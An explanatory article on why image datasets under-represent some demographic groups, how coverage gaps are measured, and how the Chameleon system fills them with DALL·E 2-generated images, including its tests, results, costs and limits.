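# Using generated images to fill coverage gaps for under-represented groups in image datasets

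## Why image datasets lack pictures of some groups, and how the gap is measured

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually with labels, that developers use to train systems to recognise faces, diseases or everyday objects. A group is all the people in a dataset who share one or more recorded attributes, such as sex, age band or skin tone. An intersectional group shares two or more, for example older women. Many datasets contain few pictures of some groups, and systems trained on them tend to make more errors on those groups. Since about 2018 researchers have tried to close the gap in coverage with generated images, which are made by a model rather than taken by a camera or scanner. Whether this can work depends a good deal on why the pictures are missing.

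### Where the gaps come from

The largest datasets come from the web, and some countries supply far more of the web's pictures than others. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced as many pictures as they could to a country in two standard collections. In ImageNet, about 45% of the pictures they could place came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, they could place roughly 2 million of 9 million pictures. Of these, 32% came from the US, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. The pictures they could place may not be typical of the rest, but they would have to be very unusual to produce a skew this large. The team also asked workers in Hyderabad to find web photographs of bridegrooms from their own communities, which a classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label "chain mail".

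A new dataset is expensive to collect and label, so developers reuse the few free ones, including for purposes their makers never had in mind. This reuse spreads the coverage gaps in those datasets.

Newer datasets are much bigger but still unbalanced. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran detectors and classifiers on all the pictures they could still download. Of the roughly 200 million people detected, the classifier labelled 42% male and 35% female. It labelled about 28% White, around four times the share of the next largest category, Black, and could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half. These labels are guesses based on appearance, and people also disagree about them. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.654 (1 is perfect agreement,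 0 is chance), and the classifier agreed with them at 0.638. The large differences are reliable, but the exact sizes of the smaller categories are less certain.

Some of the loss happens after collection. Web captions often describe their images poorly, so the makers of LAION and similar datasets used a filter built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption each into an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent its input. If the two embeddings are not similar enough, the filter discards the pair. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this step on a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, where the standard cutoff keeps the top 30%. The filter discarded material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries at higher rates than other material. Some of these groups were already scarce in the raw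 pool, and filtering reduced their share further. The filter's designers chose the cutoff to raise scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, whose geographic makeup is described above, not to exclude these groups.

Medical datasets differ because their pictures come from a few hospitals or from volunteers. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) found 21 open datasets, of which 14 named a country. Eleven of those drew only on Europe, North America and Oceania, and none of the 14 came from Africa. Where the datasets recorded the setting, it was a specialist clinic, so they miss patients who are never referred to a specialist. Wen and colleagues also point out that anonymising pictures by leaving out faces or recognisable tattoos makes them easier to publish without consent, but excludes patients whose lesions are there.

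Studies that recruit volunteers also under-represent some groups. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) used retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 92% of the participants it included from that study described themselves as white. The American AREDS trial, whose eye photographs many later studies reused, was about 96% white. AREDS studied age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina that is more common in white people (5.4%) than in Black people (2.4%). This does not fully explain the imbalance, as Liu and Wu (2022) note in *The Ethical and Societal Considerations for the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. By their figures, the disease is nearly as common in Hispanic people (4.2%) and Asian people (4.6%) as in white people, yet everyone who was not white made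 up only about 4% of the trial.

Liu and Wu suggest that unequal access to trials, or unequal interest in joining them, probably also contributed. Differences in interest can include distrust of medical researchers and refusal to take part. Enrolment figures don't distinguish people who declined from people who were never asked, although the two problems need different remedies.

### Missing records

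An auditor can count a group only if someone recorded who belongs to it, and usually nobody did. Wen and colleagues counted 106,950 skin images in open datasets and found ethnicity recorded for 1.3% of them and skin type for 2.1%. The skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest) and was devised to grade how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Among the 2,436 images for which they could find a skin type, ten showed type V and one showed type VI. Wen and colleagues attribute the missing records to the time, effort and approvals required, and to the lack of an agreed standard for what to record. Eye data are little better, as Rajesh and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. A later review, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found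 skin-tone labels in only three of the 35 public skin datasets it identified.

Recent audits use a model to infer missing labels. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) merged 29 public datasets into 1.1 million skin images and inferred the skin type of nearly all of them. Types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% in the study's baseline for dermatology visits worldwide. Children made up 3.0%, compared with 31.2% in the baseline. The team attributes the shortage of children partly to stricter consent rules for photographs of minors and partly to the archives' focus on skin cancer. Five dermatologists checked the inferred labels on 150 cases and agreed with the model more often than with one another, which supports the model but suggests that the labels themselves may be unreliable.

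More data has not fixed this by itself. Gröger and colleagues also tracked over time how many diagnoses the archives cover. The number is still growing for fair skin, though more slowly than before, but has stayed close to zero for dark skin.

For faces, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, trained a classifier on the ten-tone Monk scale and ran it over widely used datasets such as CelebA and VGGFace2. None had a significant share of tones 6 to 10, not even the datasets built specifically to test fairness. Annotators who independently judged the same people picked exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The classifier does about as well (43% and 87%). Such an audit can therefore show that dark skin is scarce, but is much less reliable for determining whether a dataset has more of tone 7 or tone 8.

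### From few pictures to more errors

Training adjusts a model so as to lower its average error over all the training images. Write *N* for the number of images, *n_g* for the number in group *g*, and *L_g* for the average error on that group. The quantity that training pushes down is then

L = Σ (n_g / N) · L_g

with the sum running over non-overlapping groups. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images and 40 of them show Black women. Their weight is 0.004. A model that gets 30% of them wrong adds only 0.12 percentage points to its overall error rate, so there is almost nothing to gain from learning features that matter for them alone. Forty pictures also contain few poses, lighting conditions or stages of a disease, and a large network can simply memorise them.

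The same scarcity makes a model's poor performance on a group hard to detect. If a test set has 40 images of a group and the model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. A single image of type VI skin is too little to estimate accuracy for that group.

The best-known demonstration of unequal error is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST reported that the false positive rates of face recognition systems differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. Results like these made two measures common. The fairness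 gap is the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups, and worst-group performance is the system's score on the worst-served group. Looking at both is best, because a developer can shrink the gap just by making the system worse for the other groups.

*Gender Shades* tested finished products from the outside, so it could not show that missing training pictures caused the errors. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) came closer to showing this with a small experiment in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*. They trained a network to tell open eyes from closed ones, as a drowsiness alarm for drivers would, after removing every picture of a person with glasses. Over ten repetitions, the network reached 91.5% accuracy overall and 81% on people with glasses. The gap narrowed as they put back more real pictures of people with glasses,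 from 20 to 100 per class, a small fraction of the training set of 26,480.

Their second test is a reason not to read too much into the first. A gender classifier trained only on white faces did just one percentage point worse on Black faces than overall. A model can do almost as well on a group missing from its training data if the features it uses for the task look much the same in that group. Models can also do worse on groups that are usually well represented. Wen and colleagues cite a skin classifier trained mainly on East Asian patients that did worse on white Americans.

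Extra pictures cannot fix some causes of unequal error, such as wrong labels. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 68.8% of the malignant lesions in the datasets that Wen and colleagues reviewed, and the rest relied on weaker evidence. If doctors misread a condition more often on dark skin, adding more pictures labelled by those doctors will reinforce the mistake. A label can also be a poor measure of what it is meant to represent. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used past spending on care as a stand-in for illness, and so rated dark-skinned patients healthier than equally sick light-skinned ones.

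Picture quality is another cause. The software that Rajesh and colleagues used rejected about 45% of the UK Biobank photographs as ungradable. Matias and colleagues note that in face photographs, a person with the darkest tone on the Monk scale can look like tone 3 under strong light. Better cameras and lighting would help here, unlike more pictures taken the old way.

Disease rates also differ between groups, and a skewed dataset sometimes partly reflects that. *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* describes a skin dataset with under 2% dark skin and notes that skin cancer is more common in light skin. Even a classifier that works equally well on everyone produces different errors when disease rates differ. If a classifier caught 90% of macular degeneration cases and cleared 90% of healthy eyes, then at the two rates given above, about 34%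 of its alarms would be right among white patients and about 18% among Black patients. Balancing the training pictures doesn't fix this, and could make it worse if it leads the model to treat the disease as equally common in both groups.

### Coverage and the most general uncovered group

To repair a dataset one needs a rule for when a group has too few pictures. The simplest is a count. Choose a number τ, the coverage threshold. A dataset *D* covers a group *g* if it holds at least τ images of that group, and *g* is uncovered if

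|g ∩ D| < τ.

*Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) uses this rule to decide which images a commercial generator should make. In its toy example, with τ = 50, a dataset has 200 pictures of women and 150 of Black people, but only 40 of Black women. Women and Black people are each covered, but Black women are 10 pictures short, a gap that checking sex and race separately would miss.

In this example, Black women are a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning an uncovered group for which every more general group is covered. Dropping one attribute at a time gives the group's parents, "women" and "Black people". Listing only maximal uncovered patterns keeps the list short. If the dataset also records age, Black women over 60 are uncovered too, because there can be at most 40 of them, but they don't need a separate entry.

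Mousavi and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 15 Asian women and 20 Asian men. The total of 35 is below the threshold of 50, so the pattern to report is "Asian" rather than either smaller group, provided the dataset as a whole is covered. With 28 Asian women and 32 Asian men, the total is 60, so Asian people are covered. Each of the two smaller groups then becomes a pattern to report, as long as women and men are both covered overall.

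Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, ten skin tones and six age bands make 120 combinations, and covering each at τ = 50 takes at least 6,000 well-chosen pictures.

One weakness of coverage is that someone has to pick τ. Fifty is a conventional example, but the definition doesn't tie τ to the difficulty of the task. The experiment with white faces suggests that a model can work well for a group with no pictures in the dataset, while 50 may be far too few for a rare disease that looks different on dark skin. Coverage also counts a group's images without considering its share of the dataset. Dark skin makes up only 5.8% of the merged dermatology archive, but that is about 66,000 images, enough to pass any likely threshold. The gap reappears only when diagnosis is added as an attribute.

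### Checking coverage when nobody recorded the groups

Counting the members of a group requires labels, and most datasets have none. An off-the-shelf classifier can supply them, but the resulting counts can be wrong. Mousavi and colleagues tested DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, on 3,000 faces, of which 20 were women's. Its accuracy was 96.5%, but only 8% of the faces it labelled female belonged to women. These two figures imply that it labelled about 100 faces female. With a coverage threshold of τ = 50, women would therefore have been counted as covered, even though the dataset contained only 20.

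Their alternative is to pay people to check the images, while asking them as few questions as possible. Showing that a group is uncovered takes more work than showing that it is covered, because someone has to rule out every remaining picture instead of stopping after finding τ members. So the method shows a worker a batch of images, up to 50 in their tests, and asks whether at least one of them shows, say, a woman. If the answer is no, the entire batch is finished. If it is yes, the method splits the batch in half and asks about each half. Because the batches do not overlap, the yes answers also give a running minimum for the number of women, and the questions stop when that minimum reaches τ.

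An example with 16 pictures and τ = 3 shows how the counting works. The worker says yes to the full set, so there is at least one woman. Both halves of eight get a yes, so there are at least two. In each half, the worker says no to the first quarter. The second must then contain a woman, because the half does, so the worker isn't asked about it. Splitting one of those remaining quarters gives two more yes answers, which raises the minimum to three and ends the count after seven questions. In the worst case, the number of questions grows like N/n + τ log n for *N* pictures in batches of *n*.

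With workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the method needed 74 tasks to confirm that a set of 1,522 faces included at least 50 women. Asking about one picture at a time took 342 tasks. Three workers did each task, and the majority answer was used. Across all the runs, 1.36% of individual answers were wrong. The 1,522-face set was an easy case because it had 215 women. For a set with only 20 women among 3,000 faces, the method needed 221 tasks, while checking one picture at a time would have meant going through all 3,000.

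A classifier can still help as a first pass if people check its labels. On a set where nearly every face that DeepFace labelled female was a woman's, combining the classifier with human checks took 14 tasks instead of 80. But these methods work for attributes that a stranger can see at a glance, such as glasses. Crowd workers labelling skin tone would face the disagreement that Matias and colleagues measured, and they could not label a diagnosis.

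### What can fill a gap

The direct remedy is to collect real pictures. Liu and Wu recommend that studies decide in advance how many people to enrol from each group. A developer can also sometimes borrow pictures from existing datasets. Matias and colleagues got most of their darker-skinned faces from CASIA Face Africa and FairFace. But if all the dark-skinned faces come from one source, the model may learn that source's camera or background. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

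Other remedies reuse the existing pictures. Oversampling repeats the images of a small group, while reweighting makes each of them count for more during training by raising the factor in front of *L_g* in the formula above. SMOTE, a method from the early 2000s, makes new examples by picking a random point on the line between one example and a near neighbour from the same class. It suits tables of numbers better than photographs, because a pixel-by-pixel blend of two faces looks like a double exposure. It makes more sense on embeddings. All three methods take little work. Yang and colleagues found only limited improvements in the medical studies that repeated minority data, which is unsurprising, since 40 pictures repeated ten times still show the same people.

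A generator might do better, because it can produce combinations that the dataset lacks. One of the two main kinds is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other, so that each improves in response to the other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real ones. A trained GAN generates images quickly, but GANs are hard to train and can end up producing the same few pictures repeatedly. This is a problem for filling gaps, because a thousand variants of five faces will satisfy any τ up to a thousand.

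To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to real images step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually. This takes longer than with a generative adversarial network (GAN), but diffusion models train more reliably and tend to produce more varied images. Both kinds of model can be conditioned, which means the network receives a text prompt or labels such as diagnosis, sex and age along with the noise, and learns which images match them. Developers can also fine-tune an existing generator by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. Researchers usually score the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the embeddings of generated images are from those of real ones. A lower score means they are closer.

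Image generators are also trained on pictures, often from the same web. Girrbach and colleagues prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, with thousands of social roles and descriptions and counted how often they generated women. How often women appeared alongside those words in LAION-400M accounted for about 64% of the variation in those counts. A developer filling a coverage gap would need pictures of people such as older Black women, but a generator trained on few pictures of them may draw them badly or draw the same woman each time.

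## Chameleon: repairing a face dataset with a commercial image generator

Chameleon is a program that adds generated images to a dataset until under-represented groups have enough. Erfanian and colleagues built it around DALL·E 2, an image generator for which OpenAI charged per image. The program first works out which images to request. It then sends DALL·E 2 a text prompt and a real photograph to alter, and discards results that look out of place or unrealistic. It treats the generator as a black box, so any other generator that accepts a prompt and an image could replace DALL·E 2.

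### Choosing which pictures to order

The order starts from the list of maximal uncovered patterns, the most general groups with fewer than τ images. Each group *M* on the list has a gap, the number of pictures it still needs:

δ(M) = τ − |D ∩ M|

A generated face needs a value for every recorded attribute, such as race and age. Erfanian and colleagues call a full set of these values a combination. A combination belongs to several groups, so one picture can help fill several gaps. Suppose each group needs τ = 50 pictures, and a dataset has 38 of Black people and 45 of people over 60. Filling the gaps of 12 and 5 separately takes 17 pictures, but 12 pictures of Black people are enough if five of them show people over 60.

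Write σ_i for the number of pictures to generate of combination c_i. The task is then to

minimise Σ σ_i, subject to Σ σ_i ≥ δ(M) for every *M* on the list,

where the sum in the condition runs only over combinations that belong to *M*. Chameleon does this first for the groups defined by the fewest attributes, and then moves on to more specific ones.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Erfanian and colleagues prove this in the preprint of their paper by starting from vertex cover, a problem already known to be hard. In vertex cover, one is given dots joined by lines and must pick the fewest dots such that every line touches at least one of them. They represent each line as a group that is one picture short, and each dot as a combination that belongs to the groups of all the lines touching it. The smallest set of pictures that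 fills every group then corresponds to the smallest choice of dots.

The proof assumes a fixed list of allowed combinations. The problem is easy if the generator can draw any combination and every gap concerns a single attribute. Each picture can then fill one gap per attribute, so the number of pictures needed is the largest total of gaps within any one attribute (12 in the example above, for race).

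For the general case, Chameleon uses a greedy algorithm. It finds the combination that counts towards the most open gaps, orders enough pictures of it to close the smallest of those gaps, then updates the list and repeats. This can produce more pictures than necessary. Suppose six groups are each ten pictures short: Black women, women over 60, Black people over 60, women under 20, Asian people over 60, and Black men. A Black woman over 60 belongs to three of these groups, more than any other combination, so the algorithm orders ten such pictures. That leaves women under 20, Asian people over 60 and Black men. None of these groups overlap, so the algorithm orders ten pictures for each, bringing the total to 40. But 30 pictures would have been enough to fill all six gaps: ten of Black women under 20, ten of Asian women over 60 and ten of Black men over 60.

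There is a limit to how bad the overshoot can get. The proof splits the cost of each picture equally among the gaps it reduces. When *k* units of gap remain, the next unit costs at most 1/k of the shortest possible order. Adding these up gives

greedy order ≤ shortest order × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/η),

where η is the sum of all the gaps, and the bracket grows like the logarithm of η. With six gaps of ten, η is 60 and the bracket comes to about 4.7. The actual ratio was 1.33, so the guarantee is loose. Erfanian and colleagues also tried the algorithm on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. At all four thresholds they tried, from 200 to 2,000, it ordered fewer pictures than choosing combinations at random or closing the smallest gap first.

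*Weighted Set Multi-Cover on Bounded Universe and Applications in Package Recommendation* (Shahbazi, Esmailpour and Sintos, 2026) improves on the greedy algorithm and uses Chameleon as its first example. When the number of groups is small and fixed, as it usually is, an exact solution takes polynomial time, roughly n^(ℓ+1) steps for *n* candidates and ℓ groups. That is still too slow for long lists, so the paper also gives a faster method whose selection never costs more than about twice the minimum. On four real datasets, none of them images, the greedy selection cost up to 1.3 times as much as the paper's and overfilled some groups. Those tests chose among existing items, each usable once, while Chameleon can order the same combination repeatedly. At under two cents a picture, the saving would be small. Avoiding overfilling seems the better reason to switch, since overfilling adds generated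 pictures to groups that don't need them.

### The guide photograph and the mask

A prompt such as "a realistic photo of a Middle Eastern woman" doesn't specify the pose, lighting or background, so the result may look nothing like the rest of the dataset. Chameleon therefore also sends DALL·E 2 a real photograph from the dataset, called the guide, and a mask that marks the area to repaint. The generator draws a new person inside the mask and keeps the rest of the photograph.

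Erfanian and colleagues tried three sizes of mask. The tightest follows the person's outline, found by a background-removal tool. A looser one extends that outline by 10% of the image width, and the loosest is a rectangle around the person. A tight mask preserves more of the original scene, but the new person must fit the old one's outline.

Chameleon also compares three ways of choosing the guide. The simplest is to pick a photograph at random. The paper proves a bound showing that pictures made this way follow the dataset's distribution if the generator changes the guide only a little. But that condition fails when the change is large, such as turning an elderly white man into a Black girl.

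The similar-guide strategy uses a photograph of someone who differs from the target combination in exactly one attribute. For ordered attributes such as age band, the difference can only be one step. The strategy leaves out photographs of the target combination itself, which is sensible because there are so few of them that the results would look alike. But this means real members of the scarce group never serve as models. A picture of a Black woman over 60 might start from a Black man over 60 or a white woman over 60, and DALL·E 2 has to supply whatever is missing.

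The third strategy learns by trial and error which attribute is best to change. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler facing several machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. Here each attribute is a machine, and a picture that passes both of Chameleon's tests is a win. The method, LinUCB, is usually written with matrices. Because Chameleon codes every combination separately, the score for changing a given attribute reduces to

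score = s / (n + 1) + β / √(n + 1)

where *n* is the number of times the program has changed that attribute for that combination, *s* is the number of those pictures that passed, and β sets how much weight to give to options with few trials. Take β = 1, and suppose that changing race has passed three times out of four, changing age has failed once, and nobody has tried changing sex. The scores are 1.05, 0.71 and 1.00, so the program changes race again. If that picture fails, the score for race drops to 0.91 and sex is next.

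The simplified formula shows that nothing the program learns about one combination carries over to another, so it needs several pictures of each combination before its choices are meaningful.

### The outlier test

DALL·E 2's output has to pass two tests. The outlier test checks whether a picture resembles the dataset. Chameleon turns each real image into an embedding *v_i* and fits a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around a set of examples without needing any counterexamples. The boundary comes from solving

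minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ε_i − ρ, subject to w · φ(v_i) ≥ ρ − ε_i and ε_i ≥ 0.

Here *n* is the number of real images, and φ maps the embeddings into a space where a flat boundary can separate them from the origin. The direction *w* and the offset ρ fix that boundary, and ε_i measures how far a real image falls on the wrong side of it. A generated image with embedding *v_g* passes if

w · φ(v_g) − ρ ≥ 0.

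The number ν caps the share of real images that can fall outside the boundary. Erfanian and colleagues set it to 0.3, or 30%, when they measured acceptance rates.

That setting could disadvantage the groups the system is supposed to help, although this is an inference that the team did not test. The boundary is fitted to the whole dataset, and the scarce groups are only a small part of it. The published version of the FERET face dataset that the team repaired has 661 photographs, of which 55 show Black people, 40 Hispanic people and 33 Middle Eastern people. At ν = 0.3 the boundary could leave out as many as 198 photographs, so it could exclude all 128 from the three scarce groups. If these groups' embeddings lie away from the majority's, the test will tend to reject good pictures of them and accept pictures that look more like everyone else. A developer can check for this by running the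 test on real photographs that were not used to fit the boundary and comparing how often each group passes.

### The realism test

The other test relies on people. Raters first look at real photographs from the dataset and mark any that seem unrealistic. This gives *p*, the chance that a rater accepts a real picture. For UTKFace, ten raters put *p* at 0.86. Then *N* raters judge each generated picture. If *m* is the share who call it realistic and *s* is the standard deviation of their votes, the test statistic is

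t = (m − p) / (s / √N)

Chameleon first assumes that the generated picture is as convincing as a real one. It rejects the picture if the probability of a result this low under that assumption is below the significance level α, so a higher α rejects more pictures.

With five raters and *p* = 0.86 it works out as follows.

| Votes for "realistic" | t | Probability of a value this low | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
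|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | −1.88 | 0.07 | fails | fails |
| 3 of 5 | −1.06 | 0.17 | passes | fails |
| 4 of 5 | −0.30 | 0.39 | passes | narrowly fails |

If all five raters agree, *s* is zero and the formula breaks down, but the verdict is obvious. So with five raters, α = 0.1 amounts to a majority vote and α = 0.4 to a unanimous one.

With only five raters, passing at α = 0.1 is weak evidence that a picture looks realistic. The test rejects a picture only when there is enough evidence against it, and five votes rarely provide that. A picture that only half of all people would find realistic has an even chance of getting the three votes out of five it needs. With 20 raters it would need 15 votes, and would get them about 2% of the time. The strict setting rejects too many realistic pictures. If raters vote independently and each accepts a real photograph 86% of the time, all five will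 accept it only 47% of the time, so the test would reject more than half of the real photographs.

The value of *p* may be too low, which would make the test easier to pass. The ten raters saw pages of only real photographs but were told to mark the unrealistic ones, and people given that instruction will probably mark a few regardless.

Human raters are slow, so Erfanian and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. None of the three image-quality programs they tried came close to picking out the pictures that people rejected.

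### How many pictures passed

To compare guides and masks, Erfanian and colleagues cut down UTKFace until 16 combinations of age, sex and race were uncovered at τ = 10, and filled the gaps with each strategy in turn. This took 831 generated pictures. Each of 27 raters judged 200 of them, which makes six or seven votes per picture. The shares that passed, averaged over the three masks, were:

| Guide | Realism, α = 0.1 | Realism, α = 0.4 | Outlier test, linear boundary | Outlier test, curved boundary |
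|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Similar | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Bandit | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Pictures made from a prompt alone looked realistic but often didn't fit the dataset. Adding random guides fixed this but made the pictures somewhat less realistic. About 70% of the pictures made with random guides passed the test of fit, which is close to the most one could expect, since the boundary can exclude up to 30% of the real images. Looser masks generally improved realism. With a random guide and α = 0.1, 69% of pictures passed the realism test with the tightest mask and 90% with the rectangle.

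Erfanian and colleagues prefer the bandit. A picture has to pass both tests, though, and the table gives the pass rate for each one separately. If the two were independent, multiplying the rates (with the curved boundary) would put 53% of the bandit's pictures through with the lenient realism test, compared with 56% for random guides, and 51% against 44% with the strict one. So the bandit is worth using mainly if the realism test is strict. It is also unclear how much the bandit had learned. The 831 pictures were split across ten settings, about 83 each, which gave it fewer than two trials on average for each pairing of the 16 combinations with the three attributes.

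### Results on faces and animals

The main demonstration used FERET, a standard collection of portrait photographs. With τ = 100, the dataset covered both sexes but not the Black, Hispanic or Middle Eastern groups. Erfanian and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a person's race, first on the original images and then on the repaired set. They also trained it with reweighting and with SMOTE, which here blended embeddings rather than pixels. All the test images were real.

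A second experiment used Animal-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal, in which cows, sheep, cats and elephants were scarce. The team set τ at 1,200. This time they also filled the gaps with real photographs for comparison, to show how much of the possible gain the generated images deliver.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of images assigned to a group that belong to it) with recall (the share of a group's images that the classifier finds). F1 is low if either is low.

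| | Original data | Reweighting | SMOTE | Chameleon | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FERET, overall** | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.66 | – |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 | – |
| Hispanic | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | – |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 | – |
| **Animal-10, overall** | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cow | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sheep | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
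| Cat | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Elephant | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

On FERET, generated images beat both cheaper remedies for every scarce group and barely changed the overall score. Erfanian and colleagues measure unfairness as

disparity = max(0, 1 − group score / overall score).

By this measure, the disparity in F1 for Black people fell from 70% to 21%. For Hispanic people it fell only from about 96% to 83%, and the classifier trained on the repaired data still identified just 12% of them. Reweighting raised the scores of all three groups, but only by making the classifier assign their labels too often. The reweighted classifier identified 86% of the Middle Eastern faces, but only 14% of the faces it labelled Middle Eastern were correctly labelled.

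These groups are very small. The dataset has 33 photographs of Middle Eastern people, six of them women. The recall figures for that group across the four methods (0, 0.86, 0.07 and 0.29) are all rounded multiples of one fourteenth, and no smaller denominator fits, so the test may have included only 14 Middle Eastern faces. In that case Chameleon found four of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 12% to 55%. All three groups improved, so the direction of the result is believable, but the sizes of the gains are much less certain, and the table of results gives no margins of error.

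Chameleon also added more images than the published gaps required. It requested 307 pictures from DALL·E 2 and accepted 231, but the published table lists gaps of 45, 60 and 67. All three gaps concern race, so one picture can't fill two of them, and the minimum is 172. The table in the preprint by Erfanian and colleagues has fewer photographs of each group and gaps of 60, 81 and 90, which add up to 231. The team most likely generated the images for the earlier version of the dataset and reused them after the counts changed. If so, the repaired groups would have had 115, 121 and 123 images instead of 100 each. The extra pictures don't overturn the result, but they mean the experiment didn't quite test the effect of adding the minimum number of images.

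A more basic limit is that the classifier predicted race, the same attribute that defined the under-represented groups, so adding pictures of Black people meant adding examples of the label "Black". Animal-10 has the same design. Any method that adds examples of a rare label should help a classifier recognise that label. These results don't show whether the added images would make, say, a smile detector work better on Black faces.

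The most informative part of the study compares generated images with real animal photographs. Erfanian and colleagues put the difference at under five percentage points. Their table supports that for cows and cats, but real images did seven points better for sheep and 15 points better for elephants. Averaged over the four animals, generated images raised F1 by 12.5 points and real ones by 18.5, so generated images gave about two thirds of the improvement that real ones did.

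With generated images in its training data, the classifier detected more of the rare animals but also reported them in images that had none. Precision for elephants dropped from 0.69 to 0.43 with generated images, but only to 0.56 with real ones. For sheep, it fell from 0.50 to 0.33 with generated images and rose slightly with real ones. Animals are probably an easy case, since the web has many elephant pictures for a generator to learn from.

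An experiment on UTKFace came closer to separating the under-represented group from the label being predicted. The classifier predicted a person's age band and did badly on female adolescents. Adding 200 generated pictures of them reduced the disparity in F1 more than any other method tested, while reweighting barely changed it and SMOTE increased it. But every added picture was labelled "adolescent", so part of the gain could have come from training on more adolescents in general, rather than on more girls.

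### What it cost, and why nobody can rerun it

DALL·E 2 images cost 1.6 cents each, so the 307 FERET requests cost $4.91, or about two cents per accepted image. The whole project, with 3,657 images and over 40,000 requests to the language model GPT-4, cost $91.90. These figures exclude the human raters. Five votes on each of the 307 images would be 1,535 judgements, which would probably cost more than the images.

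Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly any more because OpenAI shut off developers' access to DALL·E 2 on May 12, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of retired products. The company recommended three replacements, but by December 1 it had scheduled two of those for shutdown as well, leaving gpt-image-2. Chameleon can work with a newer generator, and the pictures would presumably be better. But the acceptance rates, cost and biases would be different, so a developer would have to measure them again.

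### When more generated data makes things worse

Erfanian and colleagues also adapted Chameleon to text, which let them vary the amount of generated material more cheaply. They used Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions. GPT-4 rewrote messages from common emotions to express a rare one, and the team tracked the classifier's F1 score as the number of rewritten messages grew. The score rose at first, then declined once a group had more generated messages than real ones.

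It's unclear whether the text result holds for images. In the FERET repair, scores rose even though generated pictures outnumbered real ones in all three groups, assuming the split was 60, 81 and 90. Scores might have risen further with fewer generated pictures, but the team didn't vary the number there, so the text result is only a reason to try several amounts with faces.

In another test, they removed an emotion from the training data and had GPT-4 write the examples from scratch. When real messages made up just 2% of the data, the average F1 score for rare emotions was around 0.60. With only generated messages, it was about 0.10, and at best 0.20. For a group with no pictures at all, this suggests that a developer should collect some real ones before generating any.

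### Limits of the tests

Both tests check one picture at a time, so ninety near-copies of one convincing face would all pass. Erfanian and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't guarantee that the accepted pictures as a set follow the dataset's distribution. Their proof about random guides doesn't guarantee this either, because it assumes that DALL·E 2 changes the guide only slightly, which is hard to verify. The proof also doesn't apply to the similar-guide or bandit strategies. They suggest testing the whole set and regenerating some pictures if it fails, but leave the details to future work.

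They also warn that the outlier test depends on the quality of the embeddings. It assumes that images with similar embeddings have similar content. A network trained on few dark-skinned faces may place them all close together, or far from other faces for no good reason, which would make the test unreliable for those faces.

The generator has biases of its own. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited Western and Chinese image generators, sorting the faces they produced into 24 groups by age, sex and race. Young Black women were consistently rare, even though young people and women were each well represented. Chameleon's prompts ask for particular groups, but the prompts in that part of the audit didn't, so the audit doesn't show how well these generators draw young Black women on request.

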